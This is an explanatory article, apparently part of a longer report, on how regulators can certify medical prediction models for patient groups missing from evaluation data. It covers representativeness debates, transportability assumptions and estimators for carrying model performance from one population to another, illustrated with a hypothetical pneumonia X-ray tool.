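# Certifying model performance for populations absent from the evaluation data

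## What is being certified, and for whom?

A predictive model in medicine takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and estimates whether that patient has or will develop some condition. In many countries a developer must satisfy a regulator before selling such a model. The main evidence is a test in which the developer runs the model on patients whose condition doctors have established by other means, and counts how often it was right. Those patients come from particular hospitals and years, but doctors will use the model on patients wherever it is sold. These may include groups missing from the test, such as children or patients in another country.

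Certifying the model for people missing from the evaluation data means drawing a conclusion about one population from evidence about another. Epidemiologists have long debated when this is safe, using the term external validity for whether a finding holds for people, places or times other than those studied. Computer scientists and statisticians have since built a formal theory of transportability for determining whether data from one population, plus stated assumptions, are enough to compute a quantity in another.

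The gap is common in practice. By March 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 149 AI-enabled devices with labels covering children. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the approval documents and found that developers reported including children in the validation data for 28 devices and used only adults for 22. For the other 99, the documents did not make clear whether children were included.

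### What a claim contains

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a guidance document for manufacturers, includes an example of a pre-market claim for an invented product. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency put finalising it among its top priorities for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

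The invented product reads a ten-second electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of "Disease X" in patients above the age of 22. Its developer sets two pass marks. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the software flags, must be at least 75%, and at least half of the patients it flags must have the disease. The second mark is needed because software that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. Both marks apply to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the result after allowing for chance in who was studied. The study covers 25,000 patients in five American health systems, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The software flags 4,200 of those 5,000, a sensitivity of 84%. The interval runs from 82.9% to 85%, so its lower end is well above the 75% mark.

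The claim has a measure, a threshold the measure must reach, and an intended-use population, which is the group of people written into the approval or the label. It also depends on a second threshold that is easier to overlook. Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off at which the software raises a flag. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so a buyer learns very little from a sensitivity reported without it. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested a commercial chest X-ray product that looks for consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces that is a usual sign of pneumonia. With a cut-off of 6, the product's sensitivity was 88%, and it correctly passed over 77% of the X-rays without consolidation. With a cut-off of 10, its sensitivity fell to 14%, and it correctly passed over 99%.

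### Four measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the standard measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of them with cancer. The usual advice is to treat a woman as high risk if ADNEX estimates her probability of malignancy at 10% or more.

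At that cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and missed 20, a sensitivity of 95%. It left 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours unflagged, a specificity of 64%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of discrimination, which is how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and it needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without. ADNEX scored 0.91, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

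Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The probabilities ADNEX gave the 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold and the model would flag none of the cancers.

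### Whose sensitivity?

None of these definitions specifies a population. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* discusses this omission in the case of sensitivity, the proportion of people with the disease who are flagged. Sensitivity can differ between populations, partly because cases may be more severe in one than in another, and severity changes the chance of a positive result. Ledley and Lusted, in early work on diagnostic reasoning, wrongly thought that sensitivity depended on the disease and not on the group under study.

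A claim that a model is valid has to name the population. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for whom and in what setting. One of their examples is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals. If a London hospital wants to use it, somebody has to validate it again for London, even though the model is unchanged.

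*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* takes a stricter view. It argues that good results in the development data, or at one outside site, are never enough, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Sperrin and colleagues accept part of this, since doctors always use a model later than developers test it. But they also hold that a careful internal test can replace an external one when the development data are large and already represent the intended population. The disagreement matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because on either view a certificate is an inference from the people tested to the people the model will be used on later, and the main question is how far that inference has to extrapolate.

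The inference runs from the source population, the people from whom the evaluation data came, to the target population, the people on whom doctors will use the model and about whom the developer makes the claim. For T-MACS in London, the source is Manchester's emergency patients and the target is London's. A subgroup is any part of either population that shares a characteristic, such as women or people over 80. An absent group is a subgroup of the target population with no cases in the evaluation data.

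Subgroups need separate attention because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in a group that makes up 900 of the 1,000 test cases, and 50% in a group that makes up the other 100. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, so it meets a 75% threshold despite missing half the cases in the smaller group. The FDA warns reviewers and developers about this problem.

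Often nobody has carefully defined the target population. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the official statements of use for 948 AI devices and found that 565 did not mention age. Unless a regulator knows whether a device is meant for children, it cannot judge whether the test should have included them.

### Few data, unlabelled data, no data

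Developers and reviewers use "underrepresented" for three kinds of group without distinguishing them. Some groups appear in the test data in small numbers. Others are absent from it, but the target population supplies some information about them. For the rest, neither source supplies any information.

Small numbers make an estimate imprecise. In the FDA specimen, the developer cautions that performance in patients under 40, a tenth of the participants, may be "not fully characterized", and some groups are much smaller. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the 25,000 participants, or 75 people, about 15 of whom would have Disease X if it is as common among them as among the rest. The specimen lists their sensitivity as 83.6% but leaves the confidence interval blank, as it does for every subgroup, because the data are fictitious. If the software had caught 12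 of 15 cases, the interval would have run from about 52% to 96%, so the product could be good or could miss nearly half of cases. Real products have the same problem. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* reports that AI software found a third of the lung nodules on X-rays from an emergency department, with an interval from 10% to 65%, which is the interval that finding 4 of 12 nodules would give.

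A group absent from the test data may still have unlabelled data, meaning records or images without the confirmed diagnoses needed to check the model's predictions. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, analyse the case where patients' characteristics and outcomes are available from the source population, but only characteristics from the target. This can happen when a health system's administrative records list its patients, but establishing their outcomes would take specialised assessments that nobody has carried out.

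Unlabelled data show how the target population differs from the source, and this difference can substantially change a model's error. Steingrimsson and colleagues give an example in which the model's errors grow as some characteristic increases, and people with high values of it are more common in the target. The error measured in the source then underestimates the error in the target, even though the characteristic and the outcome are related in the same way in both populations. This can be corrected only under certain assumptions, including positivity, which requires every relevant kind of person in the target to also occur in the source.

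If there are no data about a group, not even unlabelled records, nobody can measure how its members differ from the people tested or correct for the difference. Any estimate of performance for that group has to rest on other knowledge, such as physiology or how similar products have performed in similar groups.

Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval for a group only if the new patients include members of that group. Four times as many cases from the group cut the interval's width roughly in half. The cheapest new data usually come from the hospitals that supplied the first batch. Another 25,000 patients with the same racial mix would add about 15 Pacific Islander cases to the FDA's specimen. If the 25,000 came from a region where no Pacific Islanders live, the interval for that group would not change.

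An absent group poses a different problem, because a larger source sample gives a more exact answer only about the source population. Even with unlimited source data, a developer would have no observations of whether the model is right in the absent group. Extra source data can sharpen the figures used in a projection, such as the model's sensitivity in a rare type of case that is common in the target population, but it cannot test the assumption that those figures carry over. Only labelled cases from the target population can test that directly.

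### The pneumonia software

A hypothetical company has built software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested it only on adults in hospitals. The software catches 95% of severe adult cases and 65% of mild ones. Severe cases made up 80% of the cases tested, so the company reports an overall sensitivity of 89% in its submission (80% of 95 plus 20% of 65). The company now wants to sell to community clinics, where only 40% of adult cases are severe and a quarter of all cases are children. The regulator wants a sensitivity of at least 75%.

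| | Hospital test (source) | Community clinics (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adult cases that are severe | 80% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, severe adult cases | 95% | not measured |
| Sensitivity, mild adult cases | 65% | not measured |
| Children's share of all cases | none | 25% |
| Sensitivity, children | not measured | not measured |

To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the hospital figures as exact, so the difficulty doesn't come from sample size. We also leave out specificity, which a real regulator would want to see. We treat the clinic proportions as known too, perhaps from a tally of diagnosed patients, but nobody has run the software on those patients.

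The invented figures have real counterparts. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, readers of chest X-rays detect large collapsed lungs with high sensitivity but do markedly worse on subtle cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say that sensitivity typically falls when doctors take a test developed on hospital patients into general practice, where disease is rarer. A stool test for inflammatory bowel disease may be an example. *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease* reports a pooled sensitivity of 95% across settings, but 72% in the one primary-care study fit for comparison. Milder cases could explain the drop, though that study also had weaknesses.

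For children the evidence is more direct, and worse. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, collected 20 studies that applied unadapted adult imaging software to children, and 18 reported a loss of performance. The studies overlap, since they draw on only 16 groups of children. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, software for adult chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 67% on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under. Excluding children aged two or younger, and enlarged hearts as a finding, raised sensitivity to 86%. If the pass mark were 75%, whether the software passed for "children" would depend on which children and which findings the label covers. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* trained detectors of enlarged hearts on adult X-rays and found that false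 alarms in healthy children under 11 became more frequent the younger the child. Adjusting the images for contrast and quality did not fix this, so poor image matching is not an obvious explanation.

The regulator must decide whether the pneumonia software will catch at least 75% of pneumonia cases among adults who come to the clinics, and whether it will catch at least 75% among children. The hospital test included severe and mild adult cases, though in different proportions and in different buildings from the clinics. About the children, the company initially knows only that they make up a quarter of the cases.

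## Does the test sample have to be representative?

When a test leaves out part of the intended population, the obvious remedy is a more representative sample. "Representative" has a strict and a loose meaning. In the strict sense, researchers draw people at random from the target population, so that everyone in it has the same chance of selection. In the loose sense, the sample resembles the population in age, sex, severity of disease and any other characteristics the researchers compared. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define representativeness as the degree to which a sample reflects a specified population in its relevant characteristics. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which characteristics are relevant.

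In 2013, the *International Journal of Epidemiology* published a debate about whether representativeness is worth having, which epidemiologists had been arguing about for more than forty years. The debate consisted of an article against representativeness, three invited commentaries, an objection from the journal's editors and a rebuttal.

### The case against representative samples

Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, point out that immunologists experiment on hamsters that are nearly alike, rather than on a representative sample, because this makes the effect of a treatment easier to see. They think epidemiologists should aim at the same kind of knowledge. A representative survey gives a particular fact about one population, whereas science looks for "general statements about nature", which come mainly from studies that isolate a cause by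 controlling for other explanations.

One of the studies Rothman and colleagues cite is Doll and Hill's 1954 report on smoking and mortality, whose subjects were all doctors. Doctors are not representative of any country's population. But to apply the finding to bus drivers, a reader needs to know whether anything about being a doctor changes how smoke affects the lungs, and a random sample of the population would not answer that. Rothman and colleagues do accept that representativeness may be essential for opinion polls and public-health applications.

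The three invited commentaries mostly agreed with them. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, points out that geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans, and that doctors choose treatments based on trials that often enrolled patients in other countries many years earlier. The first concern is whether the comparison within the study is sound. But when a study aims to measure how common something is, Elwood calls representativeness "critical".

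In *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, Nohr and Olsen (2013) call representativeness an overrated principle, though appropriate for estimating how common a disease is in a given population. They also explain why some causal findings are specific to one population. Most diseases need several causes acting together, so the strength of the link between one cause and the disease depends on how common the other causes are. For example, an infection that kills only malnourished people will look deadly in a famine and almost harmless in a rich country.

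They also argue that a representative sample becomes dated. The planners of the US National Children's Study wanted a sample representing all births in the country over a certain period, chiefly to study prenatal causes of adult disease. By the time the children were old enough to have those diseases, the sample would have represented women who were pregnant more than twenty years earlier.

The third commentary came from researchers who recruit a birth cohort through the internet and consider representativeness usually unnecessary and often harmful. They allowed one exception that applies directly to absent groups, writing that researchers with enough money and participants would rarely study a single age group and then extrapolate to the others. The pneumonia company tested only adults, so it would have to extrapolate in this way to sell its software for children without testing it on them.

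### What volunteers do to a result

The journal's editors were less persuaded. Their strongest example was a large cohort of American volunteers in which heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke than light drinkers, even though alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. The editors suggested that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy, perhaps non-smokers who exercise and have some money, while the light drinkers who volunteer are closer to light drinkers in general. If so, self-selection distorted an association, which Rothman and colleagues thought was safe to study without a representative sample. The editors concluded that researchers should decide case by case whether to seek a representative sample.

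Both sides cited UK Biobank, a cohort of about 500,000 volunteers. Only about 5.5% of those invited took part, and Elwood offered it as an example of a good study without a representative sample. The editors expected its genetic findings to be mostly sound, because genes seldom influence who volunteers, but they distrusted its other findings.

*Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability in an Era of Digital and Big Data* (Chiolero, 2026) summarises the research that has since checked this. The volunteers were healthier and better educated than the British population. One team used a representative sample of the people UK Biobank had meant to study to weight each volunteer according to how likely similar people were to join. The team then recalculated the associations between pairs of demographic variables. Nearly all the unweighted associations were biased, some of them badly,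 and in some cases weighting reversed their direction. Another team found substantial differences in genetic results for social and behavioural traits, so the editors were too confident about the genetic results, at least for those traits.

Nohr and Olsen had reported less distortion in the Danish National Birth Cohort, where associations among participants differed little from those in the population they came from. About 60% of the women invited had joined, which leaves far less room for self-selection than 5.5% does. Nobody could have measured either distortion from the participants alone, because that takes outside information about the people who stayed away.

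An unrepresentative sample can do more obvious harm when the aim is to count something. In early 2021, a survey of US Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination. According to Chiolero, it overestimated the share of people vaccinated by 17 percentage points compared with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the official figure with about 1,000 responses a week.

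A reader who treated the Facebook responses as a simple random sample of the country would have calculated a margin of error of at most about 0.2 points. The real error was about 85 times that. The same calculation for the small panel gives a margin of about 3 points. The Facebook survey was also poor at tracking changes over time and at ranking the states. Chiolero describes its sample as representative, but it was representative of Facebook users rather than the country.

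### To whom do the results apply?

Clinicians had met the same difficulty in randomised trials. Assigning treatments by chance makes the treated and untreated groups alike, so the comparison within the trial is trustworthy, but the trial's patients may still differ from those a doctor sees. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, asks "To whom do the results of this trial apply?" and argues that researchers, journals and regulators all neglect the question.

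One of Rothwell's cases is a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, a condition that can cause strokes. Hospitals differed in how quickly they investigated patients. In Britain the median delay between a patient's last symptoms and entry to the trial was more than two months, against three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Among patients with severe narrowing, surgery reduced the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side, counting strokes and deaths from the operation, by about 20 percentage points in hospitals with a median delay of 50 days or less. In the slower hospitals the reduction was under 8 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Surgery can prevent a stroke only for a short period after symptoms, and the slower hospitals missed much of it. Matching test patients to target patients on age, sex and degree of narrowing would not have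 revealed this difference.

Another trial of the same operation, in patients without symptoms, accepted only surgeons with good safety records and at first turned away 40% of those who applied. One patient in 724 died from the operation. In 46 case series that other surgeons published over the following years, the death rate was eight times as high.

Trials also leave out whole groups. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients. More than 60% of the trials excluded people over 75, who have more than half of all heart attacks. Rothwell thinks such exclusions are avoidable, and points to an Italian trial of clot-dissolving treatment that recruited 90% of the eligible patients who reached hospital within twelve hours.

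Journals and regulators commonly rely on a table of patients' characteristics to show whom a study represents. Rothwell warns about these tables, citing two trials of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who had had a stroke or a similar episode. Patients in only one of the trials had an irregular heartbeat, but the two groups' recorded characteristics were otherwise fairly similar. Bleeding inside the skull was still 19 times as common in one trial as in the other, even after adjustment for the recorded differences and the intensity of treatment. Rothwell concludes that a reader learns more from how a study selected its patients, meaning who referred them, who diagnosed them and who turned others away, than from a list of their characteristics.

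These findings are about treatments, and the accuracy of diagnostic software may not depend on the same factors. Still, referral largely determines how ill the patients in a test are, which affects the sensitivity a developer measures. Two sets of chest X-rays could match on age, sex and race even though only one came from patients whom a family doctor had already sent to hospital as serious cases.

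### Two jobs for one sample

In 2014, Stang and Jöckel argued that a representative sample is unnecessary when an effect is the same in everybody but helps when it varies across subgroups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher replied in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014) that researchers who want to know how an effect varies by subgroup have to design the study around the subgroups.

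Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think the disagreement over representativeness arose because a sample can have two purposes. Suppose a drug works better in people with high levels of some vitamin, and almost nobody in the target population has high levels. A random sample will correctly show a weak average effect for this population, but it will contain too few people with high levels to show how well the drug works in them. A sample with equal numbers of people with low and high levels will show how the effect depends on the vitamin, but its average will be far too high for the target population.

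Sikorski and colleagues conclude that Rothman's side showed why the second kind of sample is better for understanding an effect, but not that it is better for predicting what will happen in a given population. It is also better for prediction if the researcher knows how vitamin levels are distributed in the target population, because the researcher can then recalculate the average from the results at each level. They think researchers usually lack that knowledge.

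One definition makes representativeness relative to a particular effect. The sample and the target must share the same causal structure, and the other direct causes of the outcome, or of any intermediate step, must have the same distribution in both, but everything else may differ. This definition specifies which differences are relevant, but applying it requires knowing the causal structure.

Chiolero goes further and argues that researchers should stop asking whether a sample is representative. In Chiolero's view, they should name a target population and report how far the findings inform us about it, which Chiolero calls transportability. *Representation and generalizability in clinical research*, a 2025 article for scientists who review grant applications, still takes the older view and treats representation as a benchmark of scientific credibility.

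### Measuring a model's errors

A regulator who certifies a predictive model mostly wants to know how often the model is right in a certain population, which is a descriptive question rather than a causal one. The model can do its job with predictors that aren't causes. Bashir and colleagues give the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease without causing it. Rothman and colleagues, Elwood, and Nohr and Olsen all accept representative samples for description, so their case against representativeness does little to justify testing a model on an unrepresentative sample. The FDA recommends test data that represent the intended-use population.

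The developer could still answer that software processes an X-ray the same way everywhere, much as smoke damages lungs everywhere. This argument has some merit. The pneumonia software's separate figures for severe and mild adult cases might well hold outside the hospitals where the company measured them, under conditions set out in the theory of transportability. The overall figure of 89% can't be generalized in this way, because it depends on the mix of severe and mild cases at those hospitals.

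A representative sample includes few people from small groups, so it gives imprecise estimates for them. Suppose a product's target population includes infants, who make up 2% of the people with the disease. A random sample of 1,000 cases will contain about 20 infants, hardly more than the 15 or so Pacific Islander cases in the FDA's specimen, and the interval for them will be nearly as wide. Following Rothman's advice to design the study around subgroups means recruiting more infants than their share of the population would supply, which statisticians call oversampling. The table compares a random sample with one of the same size in which the developer has recruited 200 infants, assuming the software flags 80% of infant cases and 90% of all others.

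| | Random sample | Infants oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| Infant cases tested | 20 | 200 |
| 95% interval for sensitivity in infants | 56% to 94% | 74% to 85% |
| Other cases tested | 980 | 800 |
| Overall sensitivity, simple count | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| Overall sensitivity, infants weighted to 2% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Margin of error on the weighted figure | about 1.9 points | about 2.0 points |

The simple count in the second sample is too low because infants make up a fifth of the cases tested but only a fiftieth of the cases in the population. Weighting infants by their share of the population corrects it. The developer has learned far more about infants and lost about a tenth of a percentage point of precision overall, so it is hard to see why a developer who knows that a small group matters would rely on a purely random sample.

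The correction works only if the developer knows the group's true share of the target population, which is usually easy to find for age but often not for severity of disease. The extra infants must also resemble those on whom doctors will use the product. If all 200 came from one specialist children's hospital, the interval would be narrow but might be wrong, as with the Facebook survey. And a developer can oversample only the groups somebody thought of. A large random sample may reveal failures in groups nobody listed, because it includes every kind of person in rough proportion. A sensible design might draw most cases at random and then add members of groups in which the developer already suspects a problem.

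None of this helps when the sample comes from the wrong population. Rothwell mentions the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, which gave strong protection in trials at northern latitudes and steadily less in trials nearer the equator. A trial in a northern country could have enrolled a perfect random sample of its citizens, plus extra people from every minority, and still have misled a health ministry in the tropics. Similarly, if the pneumonia company added a thousand children from the wards of its present hospitals, its data would still lack the children who come to community clinics.

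## What must be true for results from one population to hold in another?

If the pneumonia software catches the same share of severe adult cases in the clinics as in hospital, and the same is true of mild cases, the company can calculate its sensitivity in the clinics without testing it on clinic patients. The company averages the hospital sensitivities for severe and mild cases, weighting each by that type's share of the clinics' adult pneumonia cases. It might take those shares from a disease registry.

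0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%

The 12-point drop from the hospital figure of 89% comes entirely from the larger share of mild cases. On this calculation, the software still exceeds the 75% mark for adults by 2 points.

Small errors would eliminate those 2 points. A registry lists only diagnosed patients, so it probably misses some mild cases. If only 30% of the clinics' adult cases are actually severe, the sensitivity is 74% and the software fails. "Mild" may also describe different patients in the two places. Family doctors send their sicker patients to hospital, so a hospital's mild cases may be worse than a clinic's. If the software catches 60% of the clinics' mild cases rather than 65%, its sensitivity is again 74%.

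### Two conditions

Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. In the pneumonia example, whether the software catches a case is not independent of where the case comes from, because the software catches 89% of hospital cases and only 77% of clinic cases. But once you know that a case is mild, knowing the place doesn't help you any further, since the software catches 65% of mild cases in both. Detection is then conditionally independent of place, given severity, and the 77% is correct only if this holds.

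In their 2021 paper on unlabelled target populations, Steingrimsson and colleagues state a general version for any prediction model. Let Y be the outcome the model predicts and X the measured characteristics. Conditional transportability is the assumption that Y is independent of the population given X, so people with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in the source and the target. For T-MACS, the heart attack model from Manchester, this would mean that patients with the same recorded characteristics are as likely to be having a heart attack in London as in Manchester, though London may still have more high-risk patients.

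The other condition is positivity, which here means that every combination of characteristics found in the target population can also occur in the source population. The clinics' adults meet this condition because the hospital test included both severe and mild cases, but the clinics' children do not.

Some writers use "transportability" more narrowly. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* uses it only when the target population is distinct from the one in which the model was developed, such as when a model developed on hospital patients is applied in primary care. When the target includes the development population, such as when a model developed in Manchester's hospitals is applied in all British hospitals, the term is "generalisability". Steingrimsson and colleagues prove a result for each case, under nearly the same conditions.

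### The formula

A loss is a penalty for a single prediction. It can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the error rate. It can also be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient had the disease, 0 if not), which makes the average loss the Brier score. The aim is to find the model's average loss in a target population with no recorded outcomes.

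Write L for the loss on one person and x for a particular combination of characteristics. Pr(x | target) is the share of the target population with that combination, and E[L | x, target] is the average loss among those people. The overall average is the average within each kind of person, weighted by how common that kind is:

E[L | target] = Σ Pr(x | target) × E[L | x, target]

The symbol Σ means a sum over every x that occurs in the target. The equation is always true, but we can't use it yet because its last term depends on outcomes in the target.

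If x includes everything the model uses, people with the same x get the same prediction. Any difference in loss between them comes from their outcomes. Under conditional transportability those outcomes have the same distribution in both populations, so the average loss does too:

E[L | x, target] = E[L | x, source]

Positivity ensures that the source contains people with each x, so the right-hand side exists. Putting it into the first equation gives the result:

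E[L | target] = Σ Pr(x | target) × E[L | x, source]

The losses come from labelled source data and the shares from unlabelled target data. Statisticians call a quantity identified when data and assumptions determine its value in this way.

The formula does not require a good prediction model. Steingrimsson and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated datasets of the kind described earlier, where people whose outcomes are hardest to predict are more common in the target. A model of the right form had an average squared error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. The formula, applied without target outcomes, also gave 45.8. A model of the wrong form had an error of 34.5 in the source and 66.3 in the target, and the formula again gave 66.3. Both conditions held by design, so these simulations test only the arithmetic.

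A characteristic is called a prediction error modifier if the model's error varies with it, as the pneumonia software's error does with severity. If two populations differ in a characteristic that has no bearing on the error, directly or through other characteristics, that difference does not change the average loss.

Results may not carry over even if the average outcome at each x is the same in both populations. For example, people of each age might have the same average blood pressure in two countries but vary more in one. A model that predicts the average for each age would be right on average in both countries, but its squared error would be larger where people vary more. This problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no outcomes, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome determines its whole distribution.

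X may also have to include characteristics that the model does not use. A chest X-ray model may use only the image, while the company needs age or route of referral to make conditional transportability plausible.

### Three ways to estimate it

When severity is the only characteristic, the company can fill in the formula by counting. A realistic X may have a dozen characteristics, and most combinations will occur once or never, so a statistician has to fit a model to fill the gaps. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of doing this. Computer scientists use "covariate shift" to mean that the distribution of X changes while the relation between X and Y stays the same.

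One way to estimate the average loss in the target population is to use the source data to fit an equation that predicts the loss from a person's characteristics, apply it to each person in the target sample, and average the results. The estimate will be off if the equation has the wrong shape, for example if it is a straight line in age when the errors are largest among the youngest and the oldest.

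Another method is to weight the source cases by their odds of belonging to the target. If we pool 1,000 hospital cases and 1,000 clinic cases, 800 of the severe cases come from hospitals and 400 from clinics, so the odds that a severe case comes from a clinic are 400 to 800, or 0.5. For mild cases they are 600 to 200, or 3. Each severe hospital case therefore counts as half a case and each mild one as three. The software caught 760 of the severe hospital cases and 130 of the mild ones, which become 380 and 390 after weighting. That is 770 out of a weighted total of 1,000, the same 77%. The relative sizes of the two samples don't matter, because changing them multiplies every weight by the same number.

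Weighting fails if the model for the odds is wrong, and it can also be imprecise because a few cases may carry much of the weight. If the hospital test had 1,000 cases, the 200 mild ones would supply 60% of the weighted total. The margin of error would be about 4 points for the clinic figure, compared with about 2 for the hospital figure. The lower end of the clinic interval would then be 73%, so the software would miss a 75% threshold applied to the lower end, as in the FDA's specimen. Testing more mild cases in hospital would narrow the interval much more than testing more severe ones.

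The third way, which statisticians call doubly robust, starts from the modelled loss and corrects it. Suppose the company's model ignored severity and predicted that the software catches 89% of all cases. In the hospital data, this prediction is 6 points too low for severe cases and 24 points too high for mild ones. Weighting these errors by the clinics' mix gives a correction of 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 24 = −12 points, which lowers the estimate from 89% to 77%. If the loss model had been right, the errors would have averaged zero at each severity, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The estimate is therefore right in large samples if either the loss model or the weights are right, but it can fail when both are wrong.

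Morrison and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. They misspecified models by leaving out squared terms that they had built into the data. Weighting was biased when the odds model was wrong, and loss modelling was biased when the loss model was wrong. The doubly robust estimate was biased only when both models were wrong. With flexible curves in both models, its bias was about 1%, while the unadjusted source figure understated the loss by 12%.

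They then applied all three methods to a model of lung cancer risk. The source was 25,825 people who had CT scans in a large American screening trial, and the target was all American adults eligible for the trial. A national health survey included 189 eligible adults and recorded their smoking, but did not follow them up to see who developed cancer. The estimated Brier score in the target was 0.049 by loss modelling, 0.052 by weighting and 0.049 by the doubly robust method. All three were substantially worse than the score in the trial. The standard error was 53% larger for weighting than for loss modelling.

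The survey has no outcomes, so we cannot check whether 0.049 is correct. Morrison and colleagues therefore also split the trial's participants into an artificial source and target, which gave them outcomes for both. The three estimates came close to the measured value, but the uncorrected estimate did not. However, the researchers made the split so that conditional transportability held, and it may not hold for a real target population.

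### Sensitivity and the AUC

Sensitivity is an average over people with the disease, and in an unlabelled target nobody knows who they are. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, instead use the source to estimate each target person's chance of having the disease. Suppose the model flags 100 people in a target sample of 1,000. In the source, 50% of people similar to those flagged had the disease, as did 5% of people similar to the other 900. We would expect 50 cases among those flagged and 45 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 50 out of 95, or 53%.

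The pneumonia calculation assumes that among cases of equal severity, the software's scores have the same distribution in a hospital and in a clinic. Conditional transportability, with X as the whole X-ray image, would instead require a given image to indicate pneumonia equally often in both places. That is doubtful, because a faint shadow is less likely to be pneumonia where few patients have the disease. The company avoided this difficulty by considering only patients who have pneumonia, so for sensitivity it needs only the severity mix among the clinics' cases. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) uses the same form of assumption, with the score independent of the population given both the characteristics and the true disease status. To estimate the AUC, the paper also assumes that people with the same characteristics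 are equally likely to have the disease in both populations.

The AUC needs a further change. It compares a case with a non-case, so the formula has to average over pairs of people. In the weighted version, each pair's weight is the product of its two members' weights. If a case and a non-case each count three times, their pair counts nine times, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result more than they do for sensitivity. In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) worked out loss-modelling, weighting and doubly robust estimates for a single source, and Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues extended them to several.

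Liu and colleagues conclude that if two studies report different AUCs for the same test, the test may have worked equally well in both, but on different kinds of patients. They recommend recalculating both AUCs for one named target population before comparing them.

### When the target supplies only averages

Health systems often cannot share patient records because of privacy rules or commercial interests, but they may publish averages. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, proposed estimating a model's performance from such figures. The clinics' severity mix is one such summary, and it is all the company needs because severity in the example has only two values.

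The average of a characteristic such as age does not describe its full distribution. A common method is entropy balancing, which weights source patients so that their weighted averages match the target population's published averages, while keeping the weights as nearly equal as possible. According to *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026), this method gives the right answer in large samples if either the average outcome or the logarithm of the true weights is a linear function of the characteristics whose averages are published for the target.

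Matching averages can fail when neither condition holds. Suppose a group of clinics reports only that its patients have an average age of 50. They might all be about 50, or half might be 30 and half 70. If the software is less sensitive for patients aged 30 and 70 than for those aged 50, its sensitivity differs between these two populations, but weights that match the average age are the same for both.

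Sheng and colleagues let the analyst choose another form for the weights, including curves and interactions between characteristics. The form can have at most one more parameter than there are published statistics. Their method accounts for sampling error in the published averages and includes a statistical test of the chosen form. It still assumes covariate shift. Sheng and colleagues developed it for the average of an outcome, but a patient's loss can replace the outcome. Liu and colleagues give two estimates of the AUC that also need only summaries from the target.

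### Which condition can the data check?

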